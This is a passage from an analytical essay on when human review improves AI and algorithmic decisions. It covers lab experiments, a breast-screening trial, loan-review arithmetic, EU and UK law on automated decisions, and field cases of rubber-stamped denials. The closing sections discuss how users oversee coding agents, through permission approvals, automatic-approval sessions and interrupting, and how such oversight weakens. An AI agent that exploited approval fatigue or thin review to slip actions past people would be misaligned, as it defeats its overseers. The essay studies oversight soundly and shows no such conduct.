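In a fact-checking experiment in July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online in the United States each judged 30 statements written from Wikipedia articles. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. GPT-4o had no internet access, but the participants could search the web, and they earned a bonus for each right answer. When the AI gave a probability of 50 percent, people were right 62 percent of the time. When it gave less than 33 percent or more than 69 percent, they would have done better by adopting its answer.

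A second experiment compared several ways of dividing the work. "Confident" means that the probability fell outside a middle range, which differed slightly between the last two rows.

| Who decides | Right classifications |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
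| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Nearly all of the gain over the AI alone came from choosing the right cases to give to people. Showing people the AI's probability in those cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Participants spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50 percent likely. But they overrode the AI's confident answers too often, mainly because they trusted their own findings too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. A remedy for automation bias, the tendency to follow an AI too readily, would therefore not have addressed their main mistake.

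Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how human review would affect accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, when it had web access. The model alone was right 86.4 percent of the time. If people decided every statement after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. The best division would send people 13.9 percent of statements, compared with 45.5 percent for GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Reviewers can improve less on a better model, as in the 2 percent row of the bank's table.

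No participants worked with the newer model, so the estimate assumes that they would respond to its probabilities as others had responded to GPT-4o's. In a sample of 20 of the newer model's apparent errors, Agarwal and colleagues judged that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key. The participants were also laypeople, while a loan officer may know things about an applicant that nobody gave the model.

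### Radiologists with information the AI lacked

Professionals who have information the model lacks are the people most likely to improve on its results. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays of past patients. With each X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had only the X-ray. The researchers took the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the right answer, since most of the conditions have no definitive test.

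The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history brought radiologists' assessments about 4 percent closer to the specialists' opinion. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their assessments towards those predictions but did not improve them on average. It improved diagnoses when the AI's predictions were confident that a condition was absent, and made them worse when the predictions were uncertain.

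Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists revised their estimates. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Apart from a constant, the fitted model is

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × (weight of the AI's evidence) + 0.87 × (log-odds without AI).

A person who correctly combined two independent pieces of evidence would give each a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20 percent, and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by eight. Her estimate should rise to 67 percent, but with the weights above and no constant, it rises to about 34 percent.

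Radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow has already raised a radiologist's estimate, an AI that responds to the same shadow gives her less new evidence than it appears to. Sometimes she should have moved her estimate in the opposite direction. This mistake explains why uncertain predictions could make her estimates less accurate, which would not happen if she only gave the predictions too little weight.

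The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, counting $10 for a radiologist's time and varying the cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. For these radiologists, a fresh reading of selected cases was more useful than a review of the AI's output. If they had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with the AI's help, so training might change who should decide.

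These experiments used past cases and older AI systems. They all show that the choice of which cases people decide matters more than whether people see the AI's output, and that having people decide every case loses much of the benefit of an accurate model.

### A trial of selective review in breast screening

The strongest evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In one group, an AI system scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two.

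*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported in January 2026 the final results of a trial that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round or within two years. These include cancers that the readers missed.

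| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44 percent less reading in the AI group, which also had 12 percent fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. But the result rules out an increase of 20 percent or more, which was the researchers' aim. Screening also found a larger share of cancers in the AI group, and that difference was statistically significant.

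Screening with AI found more cancers, raised no more false alarms and needed little more than half the reading. This is good evidence for letting an AI choose which scans would benefit most from a second human reading. A radiologist read every scan, so the result does not show that any scan could go without a human reader. It also does not separate the effect of choosing cases from the effect of the marks on the scans. Screening has an advantage over lending, because doctors usually learn within a few years which women had cancer.

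### Where opacity enters

Opacity does not appear in the formula. It matters because it makes e harder to know. Suppose tests put the error rate of the bank's model at 2 percent, so that checking every file would do harm. Then interest rates double, and nobody can say in general how the model behaves. The bank might think there is one chance in four that the error rate has risen to 8 percent and otherwise expect no change. The expected rate is

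0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 8% = 3.5%,

which is just above the break-even rate of 3.2 percent. With free checks and unchanged officers, the bank should now have them check every file, although the model is probably as accurate as before. At 8 percent they would correct 480 errors and add 184, and that possibility outweighs the likelier one in which they do harm.

This is a narrower version of the argument for checking every decision. It applies only if there is a real chance of a much higher error rate, and only until the bank finds that the rate hasn't changed. Officers must also remain good at correcting errors in the new conditions, which they may not be if they learned their trade when rates were low. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on three tasks with examples unlike those it had trained on.

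Unfamiliar cases can also undermine the selection of files to check. The fact-checking policy of Agarwal and colleagues assumes *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that 70 percent of the statements the AI rates as 70 percent likely to be true are true. They point out that an organisation can recalibrate a model using cases whose right answers it knows, and can keep doing so as conditions slowly change. After a sudden change, the bank has no such cases yet, and a model trained in years of low interest rates may assign high probabilities to wrong predictions about who can afford the new payments.

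If the confidence score became useless, the fifth of files it selected would contain only a fifth of the errors. At a 5 percent error rate, the officers would correct 60 errors and add 38, while 400 errors stayed in files that nobody opened. A readable model's score can fail too, though analysts may find the failure easier to foresee. With either kind of model, the bank can also select files using criteria that do not depend on the model's confidence, such as loan size or an objection from the applicant.

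### Checking a random sample of the rest

To learn whether the selection still works, the bank can have officers check a random sample of the remaining files. This will correct few errors, because the sample will contain few, but it will let the bank estimate how many errors are in all the files that nobody would otherwise open, including those the model scored with high confidence.

Suppose officers check 300 of the 8,000 files and find no errors. If the true error rate were p and they noticed every error, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so the bank can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than that, though a 1 percent rate would mean 80 wrong decisions among the 8,000 files.

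The officers will probably miss some errors. If they notice 60 percent, the same clean sample rules out only error rates above about 1.7 percent, or about 130 errors. In the bank's example these files contain 100 errors, and officers checking a sample of 300 would find none about one time in ten.

A clean sample is even weaker evidence about small groups. If only six of the 300 applicants were self-employed plumbers, finding no errors among them would not rule out that the model is wrong about more than a third of such applicants. The bank would have to sample that group separately. The result also applies only to the period the files came from, and only to errors that a reviewer can recognise. To find out how many refused applicants would have repaid, the bank could lend to a few of them at random and see how many repay.

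Sampling is much better at revealing a large change. If the error rate in the 8,000 files jumped to 5 percent, officers who noticed 60 percent of errors would find about nine in a sample of 300. The bank could then suspend the model or send more files for review. It should have a second officer confirm any override in the sample, because an officer who wrongly overrides 2 percent of correct outputs would otherwise report about six errors in 300 files even if the model had made none.

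### What the calculation leaves out

Reviewing every file can reduce total harm even when it adds errors, if it catches a rare and very harmful one. At a 2 percent error rate, reviewing all 10,000 files leaves the bank with 76 more errors. But suppose one of the model's errors would do 500 times as much harm as an ordinary one, and officers would catch it 60 percent of the time. Review would then prevent harm equal to 300 ordinary errors on average, which outweighs the 76. This conclusion depends on the 60 percent catch rate, which the bank can't measure from an error it sees once in 10,000 decisions. The true rate may be lower, because reviewers tend to miss what they rarely encounter. A random sample of 300 files would include the harmful error only 3 percent of the time. If the bank can recognise the dangerous cases in advance, for example by the size of the loan, it can send them all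 to its best officers.

The calculation also treats all applicants alike. Suppose the model is wrong about 300 of 9,000 employees and 200 of 1,000 self-employed people. Officers who correct 270 of the first group's errors and 30 of the second's have corrected 60 percent overall, as in the bank's table. But they have corrected 90 percent of the errors about employees and only 15 percent of those about self-employed people. The officers may mark down irregular income, as the model does, in which case their review helps few self-employed applicants even though it looks successful on average. A bank should therefore measure d and f for each important group, just as it measures the model's errors.

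Accuracy is only one reason for review. The plumber may be owed a hearing even if the model is wrong just 2 percent of the time, and the calculation leaves out the value of that hearing. But the bank can limit the errors that hearings introduce by letting officers override the model only when a document shows that the record is wrong or incomplete. If this rule lowered the share of errors they corrected to 30 percent and the share of correct outputs they wrongly overrode to 0.2 percent, hearing all 10,000 applicants would correct 60 errors and add about 20.

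## What the law asks of reviewers and what they do in practice

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

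A bank can therefore handle the plumber's application in two ways. If an officer takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply. If an exception applies, the bank can let the model refuse him and have an officer reconsider if he asks. The second way is much cheaper because few people ask, but the review comes after the refusal. Neither way amounts to a general duty to check each automated decision before it takes effect.

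The EU is revising the GDPR, but the proposed change to Article 22 is small. According to Bird & Bird's *The Data Omnibus*, the European Commission's amendment would clarify that a bank can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. An early compromise text among national governments dropped the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will start once its members agree their own position. The existing wording applies until the two sides pass an amendment.

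### When a score counts as the decision

Many lenders buy a score from another company and leave the final decision to their own staff. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman identified as OQ had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the lending decisions.

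In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. It also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, would not have to explain the logic behind it, and the lender couldn't because it generally doesn't have that information.

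The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a national statute validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and so whether SCHUFA had broken the law. But it held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains, so an organisation cannot wait for an applicant to object before it looks for a legal basis.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, points out that whether the credit score counts as a decision is a question of fact that depends on how lenders use it. The same score might be a decision at a bank that follows it almost automatically, but not at one that gives it modest weight. Reviewers' actual practice therefore matters more than their job descriptions.

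The judgment's implications are less clear for a bank that builds its own model and gives the output to its own loan officer. If she turns down nearly everyone the model would refuse, the plumber could argue that the model has made the decision. The bank could reply that the CJEU was closing a gap that arises when two companies are involved, and that here one company holds all the information. The plumber's argument seems stronger to the extent that Article 22 is meant to protect people from automated decisions, whoever owns the software.

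But a high agreement rate would be weak evidence for him. In the earlier example, officers who cut a model's errors from 500 to 390 in 10,000 decisions still agreed with it in 95.1 percent of cases. A court that looked only at that figure could wrongly conclude that fairly good reviewers were approving the model's decisions without checking them.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) calls human oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality. The paper states that it does not interpret the law.

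This definition is demanding. An officer who spends an hour on each of 20 correct refusals and upholds them all has not improved any of them, though most people would call her involvement meaningful. The definition works better for a whole procedure than for a single case, and an organisation could apply it by counting the errors its reviewers correct and the errors they introduce.

The EDPS also recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own and arrange effective oversight. This would stop a bank from citing the officer's signature as proof that a person had decided. The bank would still have to work out how to make her review effective, although the EDPS suggests designing the screen to encourage critical thinking.

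A reviewer's lack of authority is easier to recognise. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so the group could not have helped students even if it had understood the algorithm's flaws.

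Formal authority to override a system may not be enough. The EDPS writes that staff may be reluctant to use it because they fear the consequences if the system's recommendation turns out to be right.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A minister can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

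The British test explicitly requires meaningful human involvement, which the European one leaves to interpretation. An officer who clicks "confirm" without opening the file is hardly involved in a meaningful way. But the Act also relaxes the rules on automation. Organisations can let a model make most significant decisions alone, as long as they inform the person and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British bank that refused the plumber without meaningful human involvement has therefore not necessarily broken the law, but it has to give him the safeguards that go with an automated decision.

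### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves, and its strictest general requirements apply to uses it classes as high-risk. These include assessing whether a person is creditworthy. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the provision on human oversight, requires companies that build such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The reviewers must be able to:

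- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

These are abilities, and the article does not specify how often a reviewer must use them. It requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A bank could probably meet that requirement by having officers monitor the model's overall performance and examine selected refusals instead of every file.

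Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's provision on automation bias is, to their knowledge, the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find little in the drafting history to explain why lawmakers chose this bias. The European Parliament had earlier cited experiments showing that people may trust AI more than their own judgment, and had warned that putting a person in the loop is not always feasible. The preamble of the final Act no longer mentions this.

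They also argue that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or to only one of the right ones. The company that builds the system has to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. But the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, and psychologists trace it partly to working conditions and motivation, which the builder does not control. The bank must choose competent reviewers, but it has no explicit duty about automation bias. Even if a software company put a clear warning on the plumber's file, the bank could still give the officer only two minutes to read it.

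Awareness is also a modest aim, because a builder could comply with the duty by giving a lesson like the one in Skitka's cockpit experiment. Most of the problem remained after that lesson.

Enforcement would be difficult too. Proving that automation bias affected a decision requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this is possible in many cases. An inspector could show that the officer overlooked another man's default in the plumber's record, but would find it much harder to show that the officer gave the model too much weight in judging whether the plumber's income would last. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. They also ask whether lawmakers should regulate the bias itself as a risk, rather than only requiring awareness of it.

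These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. There is therefore no record yet of how reviewers behave under Article 14.

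### Two people for one match

The Act has a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This is the closest the Act comes to case-by-case checking. Suppose one reviewer notices 60 percent of false matches, and therefore confirms 40 percent of them. If a second reviewer is equally good and the two make their mistakes independently, both will confirm only

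0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the false matches.

The independence of the two reviewers' judgments is doubtful, because a stranger who closely resembles the suspect may fool both of them, in which case the second review adds nothing. Requiring them to check "separately" should stop the second reviewer from simply endorsing the first one's answer, but both still begin with the system's claim that the faces match. In Skitka's experiment, a second crew member did not reduce errors, although those crew members also had other work to do.

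The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can lead police to jail the wrong person, as it did in Detroit, so these are among the uses where a second check seems most valuable. Governments may answer that police sometimes need to act before two trained people can compare the images. That would justify an exemption for emergencies, but this one is not limited to them.

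### A stricter rule for insurance denials

Arizona's House Bill 2175 comes much closer to requiring a check of every decision, but it covers only health insurers' denials based on medical necessity. Since July 2026, an insurer's medical director has had to review each of these denials individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

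The law applies before the denial takes effect, so the patient does not have to discover a mistake and appeal. It covers only denials, which makes sense if the aim is to protect patients from losing treatment. But the word "solely" leaves room for the problem Green found in laws about automated decisions. A director who glances at the diagnosis and then accepts the software's recommendation could claim to have relied on both. The statute sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many denials one director can sign in a day.

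### What triggers these duties

None of these rules bases the duty of human review on opacity. Article 22 and its British successor apply according to how much a decision affects someone and how far a person took part in it. The AI Act's duties apply to listed uses and increase with risk and autonomy. Laux and Ruschemeier note that even a design especially likely to cause automation bias does not make a system high-risk. Arizona's duty applies to medical denials, whatever produced the recommendation.

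A bank that replaced its neural network with a five-item points score would therefore face the same basic question under Article 22. If the bank automatically refused the plumber because of his score, the decision would still be solely automated, even though he could check the arithmetic himself. The EDPS's discussion of automated decisions also covers systems that follow fixed rules and use no AI.

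Opacity matters more for the duties to inform people. Under the GDPR, someone subject to a solely automated decision is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A bank may find this duty harder to meet with an opaque model than with a readable score. But SCHUFA refused to give OQ the details because it wanted to keep them secret, not because nobody could understand them. The legal remedy for that kind of opacity is disclosure, and human review would be a poor substitute.

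Lawmakers seem to have had good reasons for making the law's requirements depend on a decision's stakes. A wrong refusal harms the plumber equally whether or not the model is readable, and an inspector can more easily tell whether a bank refused the plumber than whether its model counts as opaque. However, banks gain little under the law from choosing a readable model, except that its decisions are cheaper to explain.

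### Clerks who rarely changed a profile

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the system assigned a profile. The clerk could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish group that campaigns on surveillance and digital rights, reported that clerks did so in fewer than one case in 100. The reasons it gave included lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and a belief that the system was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

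The figure covers real decisions with serious consequences, which no laboratory experiment can offer. It is also consistent with the fear of consequences that the EDPS describes. But nobody had established how many profiles were wrong, so we can't tell from the figure how many mistakes the clerks missed. A clerk who expected a bad result could also have entered an answer differently, which would have changed the profile without being recorded as an override.

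### Denials signed in seconds

The American insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures that the company accepted for that diagnosis. When the two did not match, a company doctor signed the denial. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) used internal company records in their ProPublica investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. They reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

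At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours in total. Nobody can read a patient's file that quickly, so the figure is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than a high rate of agreement would be. It comes from journalists' reading of company documents, not from a court. Cigna disputed the account and said the system denied nobody care because it reviewed claims only after treatment, but a denial at that stage could still leave the patient with the bill.

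PXDX is also a counterexample to the idea that readable systems encourage people to check decisions. It was a lookup list, which is about as simple as a decision system can be, and any doctor could have understood it. The simplicity may even have made checking seem pointless, since a mismatch between two codes is easy to confirm. But a doctor would have had to open the patient's file to find out whether that patient had an unusual reason for needing the test.

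### A target tied to the tool's estimate

Employers can also discourage overrides by rewarding staff for agreeing with a model. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, owned nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need nursing-home care after leaving hospital. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the health news outlet STAT in 2023, based on internal documents and former employees, that naviHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the days the tool projected. The earlier target was 3 percent.

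If the tool projected 20 days, 1 percent would be about five hours. Even if the company applied the target to an employee's average rather than to each patient, a few long stays could put her over it. She might recognise that a patient needs another week and still have a reason not to say so. Better explanations or more training might help her find errors, but they would not remove that reason.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgment and that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and calls it a guide. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

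The 90 percent figure covers only denials that patients appealed, and the complaint alleges that about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be far lower than 90 percent. It could also be high, since many patients are too ill to fight a denial.

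### Screeners who noticed wrong scores

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. A model gives them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the people involved. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) makes use of a technical fault that caused the system to miscalculate some of its inputs, so that some of the scores staff saw differed from the ones the model should have produced.

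The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the system when the displayed score was wrong than when it was right. This was true even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to go against the recommendation. The tool had also changed their decisions after the county introduced it, so they weren't ignoring it. Green cites this evaluation as an exception to his evidence about failed oversight.

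Unlike the other field records, the study identifies when the system had gone wrong, meaning that it gave a different score from the one the model should have produced. A correctly calculated score can still misjudge a child's danger, and can even be further from the truth than a miscalculated one. The study therefore shows that staff resisted faulty scores, but gives less direct evidence about whether this made children safer.

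The staff were probably helped by having heard the caller's allegation, which the model did not use, and by being able to look up the family's records themselves. If a caller described a serious injury and the score was low, they had a specific reason to doubt the score. The Cigna doctors also had files they could have opened, but 1.2 seconds per case was too little time to do so. The comparison suggests that time and outside information matter, though the two jobs differ in too many other ways to show how much.

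The study also offers some support for checking, since staff resisted many of the model's faulty scores without needing a general explanation of the model. But the researchers found the full extent of the fault by recalculating scores across many cases, which no screener could have done during a call.

### What an override rate can show

The Polish figure and the Allegheny study differ in what their authors could measure. An override rate combines corrected errors with newly introduced ones. If e is the model's error rate, d the share of errors that reviewers correct and f the share of right outputs that they spoil, the override rate is

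r = e·d + (1 − e)·f.

Suppose two loan officers each review 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong.

| Officer | Wrong refusals changed | Right refusals changed | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 19 | 4.9% | 39 |
| Second | 2 | 47 | 4.9% | 95 |

The bank would have had 50 errors without any review. The first officer reduces that number and the second nearly doubles it, but both override decisions at the same rate, so a regulator who set a minimum override rate would treat them alike.

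Reviewers cannot have corrected more errors than the number of outputs they changed, so the share of errors they corrected (d) can be at most the override rate divided by the model's error rate (r/e). If Polish clerks changed 1 percent of profiles and 10 percent were wrong, they corrected at most one error in ten. If only 1 percent were wrong, they might have corrected every one. An override rate is therefore informative only with a separate estimate of the model's error rate.

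The same caution applies to reports that staff usually follow a system. The EDPS describes a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to assess the risk that suspects would reoffend. Officers kept the final decision but often followed the tool. We cannot tell whether they deferred to it or independently reached the same view without knowing how often it was wrong and what they would have decided on their own.

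De-Arteaga and her colleagues could say more because they compared how staff responded to right and wrong scores. A bank can do something similar by checking a sample of its officers' decisions afterwards, including those where they agreed with the model. The time spent on each file is also useful, because a very short time can prove that an officer didn't read the evidence, although a long time doesn't prove that she thought carefully.

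### Approving an agent's actions

Requests for approval can multiply quickly when an AI agent does the work. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. By default, a coding agent may ask its user for permission before steps that could do damage. The user becomes a reviewer, often with dozens of decisions to make in an afternoon.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of the agent's permission requests. The company connected this with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. That is plausible, but the figure does not prove it, because careful users would also approve most requests if most were harmless. Users rejected only 7 percent, so if more than 7 percent of the requests were bad, users must have approved some of the bad ones.

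If an agent makes 200 requests in a day and a user needs 30 seconds to understand each one, careful approval will take her 100 minutes. At two seconds per request, it will take less than seven. The agent also waits while she decides, so a user who wants the work finished has a reason to decide in two seconds.

Many users stop approving individual steps. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

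This could be sensible selective review, or a mixture of trust and impatience. The figures do not show whether users interrupted in time to prevent mistakes, or how many mistakes they missed. The people who kept using the agent may also have been more comfortable with it from the start. Watching works badly for actions that take effect immediately, such as deleting a database, because the harm is done before the user can interrupt.

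### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Reviewing finished code takes longer than approving a command. In many software teams, a second programmer reads each change before the team adds it to the product. This kind of case-by-case checking long predates AI. It worked partly because changes usually took longer to write than to read, so reviewers could keep up.

Agents alter that balance by increasing the number of changes to review. Suppose a team's reviewers have eight hours a day between them and spend 24 minutes on each change, so they can review 20 a day. If agents raise the number of changes from 15 to 60 a day, the reviewers will fall behind by 40 a day, and 800 changes will be waiting after 20 working days. To keep up without more people, they would have to cut the time for each change to eight minutes.

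The faster reviews would leave reviewers a third of the time to find each mistake. Reviewers would probably also know less about the code, because a programmer who asked an agent for a change may never have read it closely, and so may be less able to answer their questions than one who wrote it herself. The team might still accept the faster reviews because each change would get an approval and the team's records would look the same as before.

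Automated tests can take over some of this work, especially where a mistake makes the program fail in a predictable way. They help less when the code correctly carries out a mistaken request. The team could spend 24 minutes on each change that affects payments or personal data and check only a sample of the others. Twelve such changes a day would take nearly five hours, leaving time to read eight of the other 48 at the same pace. The remaining 40 would go into the product without anyone reading them.
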